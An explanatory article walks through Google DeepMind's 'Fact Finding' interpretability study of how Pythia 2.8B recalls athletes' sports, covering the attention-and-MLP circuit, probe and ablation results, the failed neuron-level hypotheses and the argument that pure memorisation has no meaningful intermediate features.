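# Google DeepMind's Fact Finding series: an attempt to reverse-engineer how a language model recalls facts

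## What did the team study, and which parts of the model recall the sport?

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact the model learned in training. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model continues with "basketball". The fact is stored somewhere in the model's billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from such weights what algorithms a trained network runs.

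Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how one openly available model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They published their results in December 2023 as *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. The first post is the main text, and the other four serve as appendices that can be read in any order. The project took them roughly six to seven months of full-time work. They traced the recall of the sport to five layers of the model, but could not explain how the neurons in those layers look it up.

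### One prompt, followed through the model

Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, while rarer names break into three or more. A table, the token embedding, supplies a starting vector for every token. From there each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each of Pythia's 32 layers adds something to it. Leaving out some scaling steps, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at each layer as a plain sum:

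new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from attention heads, the only components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a weight, which is how strongly it "attends" there. It passes the vectors at those positions through a fixed linear map, its OV circuit, and adds the weighted result to the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately and has about 10,000 neurons in Pythia 2.8B. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies a non-linear function called GELU, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

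The team found that the model recalls the sport in three stages. The first two attention layers (0 and 1) gather the tokens of the name at the position of "Jordan". At that position, MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport. Attention heads in the middle and late layers then carry the sport to the last token, "of", where the model makes its prediction. The most important of these heads is L16H20 (head 20 of layer 16). Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the lookup at "Jordan" cannot depend on the words "plays the sport of", which come after it.

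Earlier work had established much of this outline. Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) had located factual recall in MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues had described a similar sequence, in which early MLP layers enrich the subject and later attention heads extract the attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) had shown that for many relations the step from subject to attribute is approximately linear. Gurnee and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) had studied how early neurons combine tokens into concepts. The DeepMind team hoped to explain the early MLP layers neuron by neuron, which none of these works had done.

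### Why superposition, and why athletes

The team used sport to study a more general phenomenon called superposition. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues found a small example in the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase and to other things, and only their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations.

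This is a serious obstacle to circuit analysis, the search for the set of components that together carry out a task. Researchers usually start at the output, find the few components that affect it most, then find what feeds those, and continue working backwards. This method works when few components matter at each step, but it can't isolate them when thousands of neurons each contribute a little and also serve other purposes. Nanda and colleagues observe that nearly all existing work had relied on circuits being sparse, and that researchers had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention heads, even though MLP layers hold most of a model's parameters.

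The team had several reasons to expect superposition in factual recall. First, a model only has to learn an algorithmic skill once, but there are always more facts that would improve its predictions, so training rewards packing them tightly. The team guesses that a model like GPT-3, which has 4.7 million neurons, stores more facts than it has neurons. Second, facts of one type pack well because they rarely interfere with each other. The model never needs Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token, for example. Third, the model has to combine tokens to recognise names. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" are unrelated people whose names overlap, so the embedding of a single token usually isn't enough to determine the person's sport, if any. The model has to compute a logical AND over the tokens, a step that the literature calls detokenisation.

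Athletes suited the study because each sport has many of them, and each of the three sports the team used has a single-token name. The team preferred to understand one narrow case in depth before asking how far it generalises.

### The prompt and the 1,500 names

Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task competently for a large number of athletes. Every prompt was one-shot, meaning it opened with one worked example. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) prints the full prompt, which has the line "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" followed by a second line of the same form that stops just before the sport. The example improved the model's performance considerably. The team guessed that it signals that a sport should come next; without it, the model put significant weight on continuations such as "his" or "her".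 They chose golf so that the example would not favour any of the three possible answers, baseball, basketball and American football.

The team took the names of several thousand athletes from Wikidata, an open database, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the second post, *Simplifying the Circuit*, that this filter probably introduced some selection bias. If the model had merely guessed among three sports for a thousand athletes, about 333 guesses would have been right, and those names would look like remembered facts. The 50% threshold, measured over the whole vocabulary, makes such cases rarer but doesn't exclude them. The dataset is also small relative to the part of the model under study. With 1,500 facts and five MLP layers of about 10,000 neurons each, many different explanations fit the data.

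### Working backwards from the output

To find which components matter, the team used patching. They ran the model on one prompt, such as one about Tim Duncan (basketball), replaced a component's output with its value on another prompt, such as one about George Brett (baseball), and looked at how the prediction changed. They used a refinement called path patching, which restricts each replacement to a single path through the model. In the first experiment, that path ran directly from a component at the last token to the unembedding, and the team measured how much the gap between the two sports' logits changed. A large drop means that the component was pushing the output towards "basketball" directly, rather than through later components.

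Only a few components had much effect, and several of them were attention heads. The six most influential heads attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they attended to the beginning-of-text marker or the line break, where heads tend to attend when there is no relevant information to move. Since a head applies only a linear map to the information at the positions it attends to, the sport must already be represented linearly at the last name token.

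The team next used patching to find what these heads were reading there. For five of the six, a large part of it was the output of L16H20. At the last token of the prompt, L16H20 copies the sport from the name straight to the output. It also attends to its own position at the last name token and writes the sport back into the residual stream, in a form that the later heads carry to the last token of the prompt. AutoCircuit's *Sports players official*, a later reconstruction of the circuit in code, lists the five heads as L17H30, L19H24, L21H9, L22H15 and L22H17. L19H24 mattered consistently only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and a fraction of the baseball players. L16H20 drew mainly on the earlier MLP layers at the last name token.

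These results allowed a drastic shortcut. A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property, here the sport, from a model's internal vector. Researchers normally train one on labelled examples, but the team built theirs from weights the model already had, by chaining L16H20's OV circuit to the unembedding:

score(sport) = u(sport) · W(x − m)

Here x is the residual stream at the last name token, m is the average of x over the data, W is the head's linear map, and u(sport) is the unembedding vector for "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The sport with the highest score is the probe's answer. Replacing everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this probe lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Accuracy started at 100% because the team selected names for which the model gave the correct sport more than half of the probability, which always makes it the model's first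 choice. Long names probably account for part of the two-point loss. The probe always reads the last token, but L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one, perhaps because the first four tokens of a five-token name already identify the athlete.

For much of the project, the team used an ordinary trained probe, which is quicker to set up. A probe derived from the model's weights corresponds to something the model actually does, is harder to overfit, and uses no training data.

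### How early the sport appears, and what the lookup needs

The same probe can be applied to the stream at earlier layers if m is the average for that layer. This amounts to replacing everything the layers in between would have added with its average value (a mean ablation). The probe was right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by about layer 8.

The team then removed parts of the model and its input to see which the lookup needed, starting with the context. When they gave the model only a name, such as "George Brett", after a beginning-of-text marker, the probe lost little accuracy. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports a matching result from the later stage of the circuit, also in Pythia 2.8B. Some heads extract "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name even when the prompt asks for his country. Both findings fit a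 lookup that runs whenever the name appears, whatever the question. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) still describes factual recall as involving a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name.

The team next mean-ablated all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards, which reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas ablating attention layer 0 or 1 reduced it severely. The model has therefore nearly finished combining the parts of the name before layer 2, and after that a plain stack of MLP layers operates on one vector. Finally, the team mean-ablated MLP layer 1, which also had little effect. The table gives accuracy for names of all lengths; a random guess among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

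| Parts of the model left in use | Sport read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | From the model's own output | 100% |
| Whole model up to the probe | Before layer 16 | 98% |
| Whole model up to the probe | After layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | After layer 6 | 85% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | After layer 15 | 94% |
| As above, MLP layer 1 also ablated | After layer 6 | 81% |
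| As above, MLP layer 1 also ablated | After layer 15 | 90% |

Layer 6 is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly with each added layer, with diminishing returns from about layer 5, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have worked. The team believes that MLP layers after the sixth mostly amplify a sport that earlier layers have already found. That may be right, but amplifying answers that are already correct would not explain the nine-point rise in accuracy from 85% to 94%. For some athletes, the later layers must at least be strengthening a signal that was too weak to produce the right answer, and they may be looking up a few sports themselves.

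The percentages also depend on the method of ablation. Miller and colleagues rebuilt the circuit for three-token names and tested it by replacing everything outside it, first with averages and then with activations from an athlete in a different sport. The two tests gave very different accuracies, and the circuit scored 0% in the second. That is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems, because the replaced parts were pushing the model towards a wrong sport, whereas averages don't favour any particular athlete's sport. Miller and colleagues conclude that the result does not count against the DeepMind team's hypothesis, which was about where recall happens; the team did not claim to have found the whole circuit. But a figure such as 85% describes the lookup layers only when the rest of the model is held at its average.

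### The effective model for two-token names

For athletes with exactly one token for the first name and one for the last, the team could simplify the first stage further. In Pythia the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input side by side. MLP layer 0 therefore receives nothing except the embedding of the token at its own position, and its output depends on that token alone. It works as a second embedding table. The team also froze the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1, fixing how strongly each head attends to each position at its average. What reaches layer 2 is then a sum of three vectors:

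combined name = F(first name) + L(last name) + constant

L is the last name's embedding plus its entry in the second table. F is the first name's embeddings after the frozen heads of layers 0 and 1 have moved them to the last name's position. The constant comes from the beginning-of-text marker. F and L place their tokens in different parts of the vector space, so the first name "Duncan" remains distinguishable from the surname "Duncan".

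Nanda and colleagues use the term "effective model" for this sum followed by MLP layers 2 to 6 and a linear readout of the sport. On two-token names, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered accuracy, and freezing the attention patterns as well lowered it only a little more. Their summary of this version gives 86% accuracy for a readout along L16H20's directions. That figure is not directly comparable to the 81% and 85% above, which also cover longer names.

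The effective model narrows the question to how five MLP layers connect "Tim" and "Duncan" to basketball without attention or outside context. The sum of the two token vectors carries only what each token reveals separately. That sometimes includes a hint of the sport, as with a famous and unusual surname, but the sum contains no information about the pair.

### Multi-token embeddings

The circuit led the team to a broader hypothesis, that early MLP layers extend the model's token embedding table. The ordinary table has one vector for each of roughly 50,000 tokens. The early layers would do the same for things whose names span several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan" (two tokens) or "Queen Elizabeth II" (three). They would recognize the name from the most recent tokens and produce a single vector for it on its last token, called a multi-token embedding. Attributes the model knows would correspond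 to directions in the space of these vectors. Michael Jordan's vector would point strongly along a "plays basketball" direction, and along others for his team and profession. The fifth post tests a related but stronger hypothesis, that early layers in general process only nearby text.

There is less evidence for the general version than for athletes, and Nanda and colleagues present it as an extrapolation from one detailed case, broadly supported by earlier literature. They do not expect it to cover recall that takes several steps of reasoning. The linear part of the account also has limits. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and found a linear map that recovered the attribute for most subjects in only 48% of them. In a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues report that such a map reproduces the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% of the time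 for a person's father. An athlete's sport is a favourable case for a linear map because there are three possible answers and hundreds of examples of each.

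## What happened when the team tried to explain the lookup layers neuron by neuron?

In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team judges that the ambitious form of its attempt to explain the effective model's five MLP layers mostly failed. The team proposed two hypotheses about the mechanism, single-step detokenisation and hash and lookup, and deliberately made them strong enough to yield testable predictions. The experiments contradicted single-step detokenisation and the strong version of hash and lookup, but could neither confirm nor rule out a weaker version of hash and lookup. Nanda and colleagues caution that both hypotheses came from Nanda's intuitions and that many others are possible.

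### Why the lookup needs a logical AND

The model should connect Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without concluding that anyone called Michael Duncan plays it too. A single neuron can compute the AND that this requires. Let is_michael be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let is_jordan work the same way for the last name. ReLU is a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The neuron

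ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1)

then gives 1 for Michael Jordan (1 + 1 − 1). It gives 0 for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan (1 + 0 − 1), and also for Keith Smith, where ReLU turns −1 into 0. This is exactly a logical AND. Pythia's GELU is a smoothed ReLU and can do nearly the same.

One such neuron per athlete would work, but the model would need a separate neuron for every person it knows, with no superposition at all. Sharing neurons between athletes runs into an obstacle. For two-token names, as Google DeepMind found when simplifying the circuit, the input to the lookup layers is close to a plain sum of name vectors. A neuron takes a weighted sum of that input, so before the non-linearity its value for a name is (leaving out a rescaling step)

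s(first, last) = a(first) + b(last) + c

where a and b are the contributions of the two tokens and c is a constant. Swapping the last names of two people leaves the total unchanged:

s(Michael, Jordan) + s(Tim, Duncan) = s(Michael, Duncan) + s(Tim, Jordan)

The sums s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) and s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan) both equal a(Michael) + a(Tim) + b(Jordan) + b(Duncan) + 2c. Suppose the neuron fires only when s is above some threshold t. If it fires on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the first sum is greater than 2t, and so is the second. At least one term in the second sum must then be above t, so the neuron also fires on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, whatever its weights are.

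A model can get around this in two ways. In single-step detokenisation, individual neurons produce false alarms, but these cancel out across many neurons. In hash and lookup, the model first transforms the input so that it is no longer a sum.

### Single-step detokenisation

Under this hypothesis, each neuron fires for many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute roughly (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It would fire wrongly on Tim Jordan, and it would output facts about both players whenever it fired. But the other neurons that fire for Michael Jordan would each also fire for a different set of athletes. When the neurons' outputs were summed, the facts about Jordan would add up, while the noise from facts about other athletes would mostly average out.

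Earlier evidence made this plausible. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each looked almost perfectly selective for one of 21 compound words, such as "prime factors". On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Such phrases can share neurons because only one of them can occur at a given position, and facts about athletes can share neurons for the same reason.

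Later theoretical work showed that one layer can compute many ANDs this way. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer in which each neuron connects to a random subset of yes-or-no inputs and fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that connect to both members of a pair shows whether that pair is present, with little error as long as few inputs are active at once. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number of neurons required grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. With one neuron per pair, it would grow with the square. The proof covers very large networks and reading one pair at a time. Reading "basketball" would mean combining hundreds of pairs, and their small errors might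 add up. Still, single-step detokenisation was a serious possibility, though it was not yet clear whether Pythia uses it.

The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- The MLP layers work side by side, each reading the name tokens directly, and none depends on what an earlier one has worked out.
- The same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, because every fact requires the same AND.
- The neurons that pass the sport to L16H20, the main head that extracts it, compute the AND with their own GELU.

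### Do the layers build on one another?

To test the first prediction, the team mean-ablated the path between each pair of MLP layers, while the attention heads that extract the sport still received each layer's actual output. This would have little effect if the layers worked independently, but performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that started at MLP layer 2. The drop was clearer in the model's loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable, than in its accuracy. This is expected when many components contribute to one answer, because cutting a single connection makes the correct answer less probable but rarely changes which answer ranks first.

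Google DeepMind treats this as fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the last name's vector. Layer 3 would have adapted to the doubled vector, so the ablation would disrupt layer 3 even if layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

In the comments on the main post, WCargo asked whether layers 2 to 6 might all be doing essentially the same computation, each in a different superposed form, so that the model becomes more confident with every layer. WCargo linked to *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, which is about whether a network can contain separate modules that run independent algorithms in parallel. Nanda replied that the layers depend on one another in important ways and that patching their internal connections breaks things. This reply rests on the path experiment,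 so the same loophole applies to it. The test of the third prediction, described below, closes much of that loophole.

### Do the same neurons serve every fact?

It was difficult to collect other facts that the model knew about many athletes, so the team tested the second prediction on Michael Jordan alone. Google DeepMind lists nine facts about him that the model could complete:

- his sport, his league (the NBA) and his team (the Chicago Bulls)
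- the state where he went to college (North Carolina)
- the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and a year he played at the Olympics (1992)
- his shirt number (23)
- the film he starred in (*Space Jam*)
- the team he owned (the Charlotte Hornets)

The team ablated each neuron in layers 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" token, one at a time, and recorded how the log probability of each correct answer changed. For answers longer than one token, they measured only the first token. The third post describes ablating a neuron by replacing its value with its average over all the athletes, but the first describes replacing it with its values on 64 randomly chosen athletes from other sports. For each pair of facts, the team then calculated the correlation between the neurons' effects on the two facts.

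Single-step detokenisation predicts high correlations, but they were very low. Only the draft year and the Olympic year were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years. The low correlations rule out neurons that output everything the model knows about Jordan, but not neurons that each output a few of the facts. The test also covers only one very famous athlete. Individual effects are harder to interpret because other components may compensate when a single neuron is ablated.

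The result may not carry over to other models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to 200 popular entities, such as people and cities, in Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of the entities, reversing the sign of one neuron's activation selectively damaged the model's recall of facts about that entity. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested, none of them a Pythia model. The neurons they found also respond to misspellings and aliases, so they do not look like simple ANDs over particular tokens.

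### Which neurons compute the AND?

To test the third prediction, the team needed a measure of how much any quantity in the model behaves like an AND. They called theirs the non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the last name is Jordan, and let E stand for the average activation over the names that fit a description:

excess = E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

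The last term corrects for activations whose average is far from zero. The table works the formula out for three simple neurons.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Linear (is_michael + is_jordan) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The excess is zero for any neuron that adds up a contribution from each token. To measure it in the real neurons, the team used every combination of about 100 first names and 100 last names from athletes with two-token names. Each athlete had one name that matched on both tokens, about 100 that matched only on the first, about 100 that matched only on the second and about 10,000 that matched on neither.

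A neuron can have a positive excess without computing the AND, if it amplifies an AND that earlier layers computed. The team therefore measured each neuron's excess before and after its GELU and credited the neuron only with the increase. They counted a negative excess before the GELU as zero. Otherwise, a neuron whose excess rose from −1 to nearly zero would have received credit for an AND it never produced. They multiplied each neuron's increase by the strength of its direct effect on L16H20, summed the results over layers 2 to 6, and divided the sum by the total excess reaching the sport probe through that head.

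If single-step detokenisation were correct, close to 100% of the AND should come from the neurons that pass the sport directly to the head. The median across athletes was about 23%. For a typical athlete, most of the AND was already present in what those neurons received from earlier MLP layers. This also answers most of the objection to the path experiment, because a fixed change to each token's vector, such as doubling it, still leaves a plain sum, which has zero excess. Earlier layers must therefore be combining the two names, and later layers must be using the result.

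Google DeepMind considers the 23% strong evidence but does not want to rely on it too heavily, because the calculation takes differences of differences of differences and involves many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine them. The team reports that other choices gave similar results. One doubtful choice is counting negative excess as zero. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a neuron could compute an AND by outputting a small negative value for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and zero for Michael Jordan. The team's attempts to account for this gave figures far below 100%.

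### Hash and lookup

After single-step detokenisation failed as an explanation, the hash and lookup hypothesis could explain why the model would need intermediate steps. In computing, a hash function turns each input into a code that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated codes. Under this hypothesis, the first few MLP layers turn each name into a code nearly orthogonal to those of all other names, including names that share a token with it. Later layers then map the codes to facts.

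Such codes would remove the obstacle that the sum of tokens creates. Write h(name) for a name's code, with length 1, and give a "baseball neuron" input weights equal to the sum of the codes of all baseball players:

w = h(player 1) + h(player 2) + h(player 3) + …

The neuron's weighted sum is about 1 for a baseball player, because one term of w matches the player's code exactly and the others contribute almost nothing, and about 0 for anyone else. The neuron no longer activates for a non-player who has one player's first name and another's last name. Different facts can also use different neurons, such as one for baseball and another for teams in Chicago, which fits the low correlations across the nine facts about Jordan.

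Under the strong form of the hypothesis, only the lookup layers contain facts. The hashing layers do not depend on what the model knows, so they should process "Michael Jordan" and an invented name the same way. The team did not expect this to be literally true. Even if the early layers did pure hashing at some point in training, they would probably later store some information about familiar names as well.

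### Evidence for and against hashing

Probes gave the first evidence against pure hashing. The team trained a linear probe for the sport after each layer of the effective model, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this with ten random splits because the dataset is small. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers from about 50% on the summed tokens, which is above chance probably because some tokens are associated with a particular sport. If the early layers only produced random-looking codes, training on some names' codes would not help the probe classify other names, so accuracy would have stayed at its starting level until lookup began and then jumped. Accuracy did increase markedly between layers 4 and 5, however, which suggests that layer 5 specialises to some extent in lookup.

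Nanda and colleagues also found weak evidence against pure hashing in the sizes of the MLP outputs. They combined the single-token first and last names in the dataset and separated known athletes from unknown combinations. The known athletes' names produced larger MLP outputs, even in layer 1, which the effective model leaves out. The team found that layer 1 seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, but matters little for identifying the sport. They consider the size difference weak evidence because a hashing mechanism could process common names more efficiently without using their meaning.

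The evidence in favour comes from a test of whether the layers break up the linear structure of the names. If a layer were linear, its outputs would satisfy the same equation as the sum in the proof above:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

The team took pairs of known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and swapped their last names to get Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They measured the distance between the midpoint of the layer's outputs for the original pair and the midpoint for the swapped pair, then divided it by the same distance measured with arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped pair. The result is 0 if the layer fully preserves the linear structure, and close to 1 if the swapped names have no more in common with the original pair than random names do.

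| What the team measured | Linear structure broken |
|---|---|
| Outputs of most MLP layers from 2 to 6 | 60–70% |
| MLP outputs after randomly shuffling the weights | 20–40% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

Any non-linear layer breaks some linear structure, so the comparison with shuffled weights is the most informative. The trained layers break considerably more of this structure than the shuffled ones, which suggests that training favoured breaking it. The team also found no significant change when they started from unknown names, as one would expect of a hash that works on any combination of tokens. But the test does not show that hashing is the main function of these layers, because a layer that detected Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and added "basketball" only for them would also break the linear structure.

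This leaves what the team calls partial hash and lookup. The mechanism is still mostly hashing followed by lookup, but the early layers already contain some readable information about the sport, which later layers reinforce. The team's evidence broadly supports this hypothesis, but they describe it as extremely hard to falsify. It does not specify how much information the early layers should contain or where hashing should end, so it is compatible with either a smooth rise or a jump in probe accuracy. The same results also fit an explanation without hashing, in which the early layers might compute a weak version of "plays baseball" and later neurons might amplify it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the later neurons respond to information about each athlete or to a signal that all baseball players share.

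### The baseball neuron

L5N6045, neuron 6045 of layer 5, looked suitable for such a test. It activates more on baseball players than on other athletes, with a ROC AUC of 89.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time (50% would be chance). Through L16H20, it also raises the score for baseball and lowers the score for football. Mean-ablating it increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to the typical probability of the correct answer falling from about 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero increased the loss to 0.559, equivalent to a probability of about 57%. This is a large effect for one neuron among about 50,000, in a computation that otherwise seemed spread over very many. The neuron accounts for only part of the rise in probe accuracy at layer 5.

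The neuron partly amplifies an existing baseball signal. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball, and 0.456 with the neuron's own output weights. Two random directions in Pythia's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team removed both directions from the input weights, along with the direction that separates baseball from the other two sports, the AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron must therefore also read something else, which could be information about individual athletes, as in a lookup table, or an earlier baseball signal in a different form.

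The neuron probably doesn't respond only to baseball in general text, though the team did not study this in detail. In news articles, it activated in baseball-like contexts and sometimes for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also activated on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that it activates on "goal" because it also suppresses American football, and goalkeeping is a sign that "football" means soccer.

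The team then tested whether the neuron uses information about individual athletes. For each athlete, they took the residual stream vector and removed everything that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce. With about 1,500 other athletes, this removed about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. If the remainder contained only what was unique to that athlete, a neuron that only amplified a shared baseball signal should have performed at chance. The neuron's actual AUC was about 60%, which initially excited one member of the team.

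The result was uninformative because the procedure may not remove everything the athletes share. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. Each of the other vectors then contains only a noisy copy of that direction, and even a combination of them may not reproduce it exactly. Some of the shared signal is left in the remainder, so a neuron that only amplifies that signal could also score above 50%. Google DeepMind included the experiment as a lesson for other researchers.

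All of these tests are limited by having only 1,500 facts for about 50,000 neurons, a weakness Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. They expect Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in total. If so, most of what these neurons store would be unrelated to athletes' sports, and a neuron that looks like noise on athletes' names may have a clear role on other text.

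## Can memorised facts be explained, and what is lost if they are not?

The neuron-level hypotheses failed, but that left open whether a better hypothesis would have succeeded. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that purely memorised facts have no explanation of the kind the team was looking for, because a network that only memorises has no meaningful intermediate steps.

### The argument from pure memorisation

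In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers barely helps you work out Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, rules learned from old examples carry over to new ones. The post illustrates the difference with coloured points on a plane. If the colours are random, a model has to memorise every point. If the points form a checkerboard of nine clusters, a model can work out the colour of a new point from the cluster it belongs to.

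The argument depends on a distinction between two types of feature. A microfeature describes one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes many examples, such as "first name is George" or "lies in cluster 4", and it is relevant if it helps to predict the answer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures. If it had any, a model could use them to make informed guesses about new examples.
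2. The intermediate states of a network that does such a task can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures and combinations of microfeatures. Pythia does carry "first name is George" through the lookup layers, but this does not explain how it finds the sport.
3. A combination of microfeatures is a list of numbers, one for each example, and no general property summarises the list.
4. The only exact interpretation of the network is therefore the complete list of inputs and outputs, which is the lookup table itself.

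"Plays basketball" is a useful general property, but it is also the answer the model is looking up, so Google DeepMind counts only features that are available before the lookup.

The third step holds for any neuron, as long as the set of possible inputs is finite. Take a hypothetical neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. It is exactly equal to

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

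with one term for every athlete. Each neuron is thus a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables. Training searches for tables whose sum gives the right answers. The invented example below has two neurons and four athletes, and a positive total means basketball.

| | LeBron James (basketball) | Michael Jordan (basketball) | Aaron Judge (baseball) | Babe Ruth (baseball) |
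|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Neither neuron separates the two sports on its own. Neuron 1 is higher for Judge than for Jordan, and neuron 2 is higher for Ruth than for James. Only their sum separates the sports for all four athletes, and each neuron can be described only by listing its values.

The same rewriting works for networks that generalise. A neuron in an image classifier can also be described as a list of numbers, one per image, but it may have a better description, such as "detects a vertical edge on the left". That description exists because edges are macrofeatures of images. Google DeepMind claims that a neuron in a pure memorisation task has no better description than its list of numbers.

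### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Many real tasks fall between the two extremes. The plural of an English noun usually ends in "s", but a model still has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb". The term also covers pairs of facts that are individually unpredictable but correlated, because a model can store them more efficiently together than apart. These tasks have relevant macrofeatures that researchers can reasonably look for inside the model, but the exceptions still require pure lookup.

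The sports task is almost pure memorisation. However, just the last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and Pythia may also use the name's cultural origin. The team ignores such hints because the model does much better than these hints alone would allow. That is reasonable for most athletes, but some of the information about sport in the early layers may come from ordinary generalisation.

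Facts about athletes are also correlated. Anyone who plays in the NBA plays basketball, so a model could save space by storing the league and the sport together. The team found low correlations in its test on Michael Jordan, so there is little sign that Pythia does this at the level of single neurons.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument is nearly true by definition, and it is narrower than it first appears. It concerns what the intermediate states mean and has little bearing on how a network organises its storage. A programmer can explain exactly how a hash table finds each entry, even though the entries are arbitrary and their addresses mean nothing.

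Google DeepMind concedes this point and gives the example of bagging, a machine-learning method that trains many classifiers on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. A network that memorises might work similarly, with each neuron acting as a weak classifier whose errors are uncorrelated with those of the others. Such a scheme would be orderly but have no meaningful intermediate features. The team knew no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, since each one it disproved had many neighbours that were harder to disprove. It also doubted that finding such a scheme would be of much practical use. Another option it mentions is to ask why a model gives an answer instead of how, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour.

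The second step of the argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model won't represent properties it doesn't need. One reader suggested that language models might memorise as people do, by noticing coincidences. To remember that the code "VA==" stands for the letter T, a person might notice that adding T gives VAT, and store a link from the code to "value added tax". The intermediate step would then have a meaning, even though the fact is arbitrary. Nobody has shown that models do this, but the argument doesn't exclude it.

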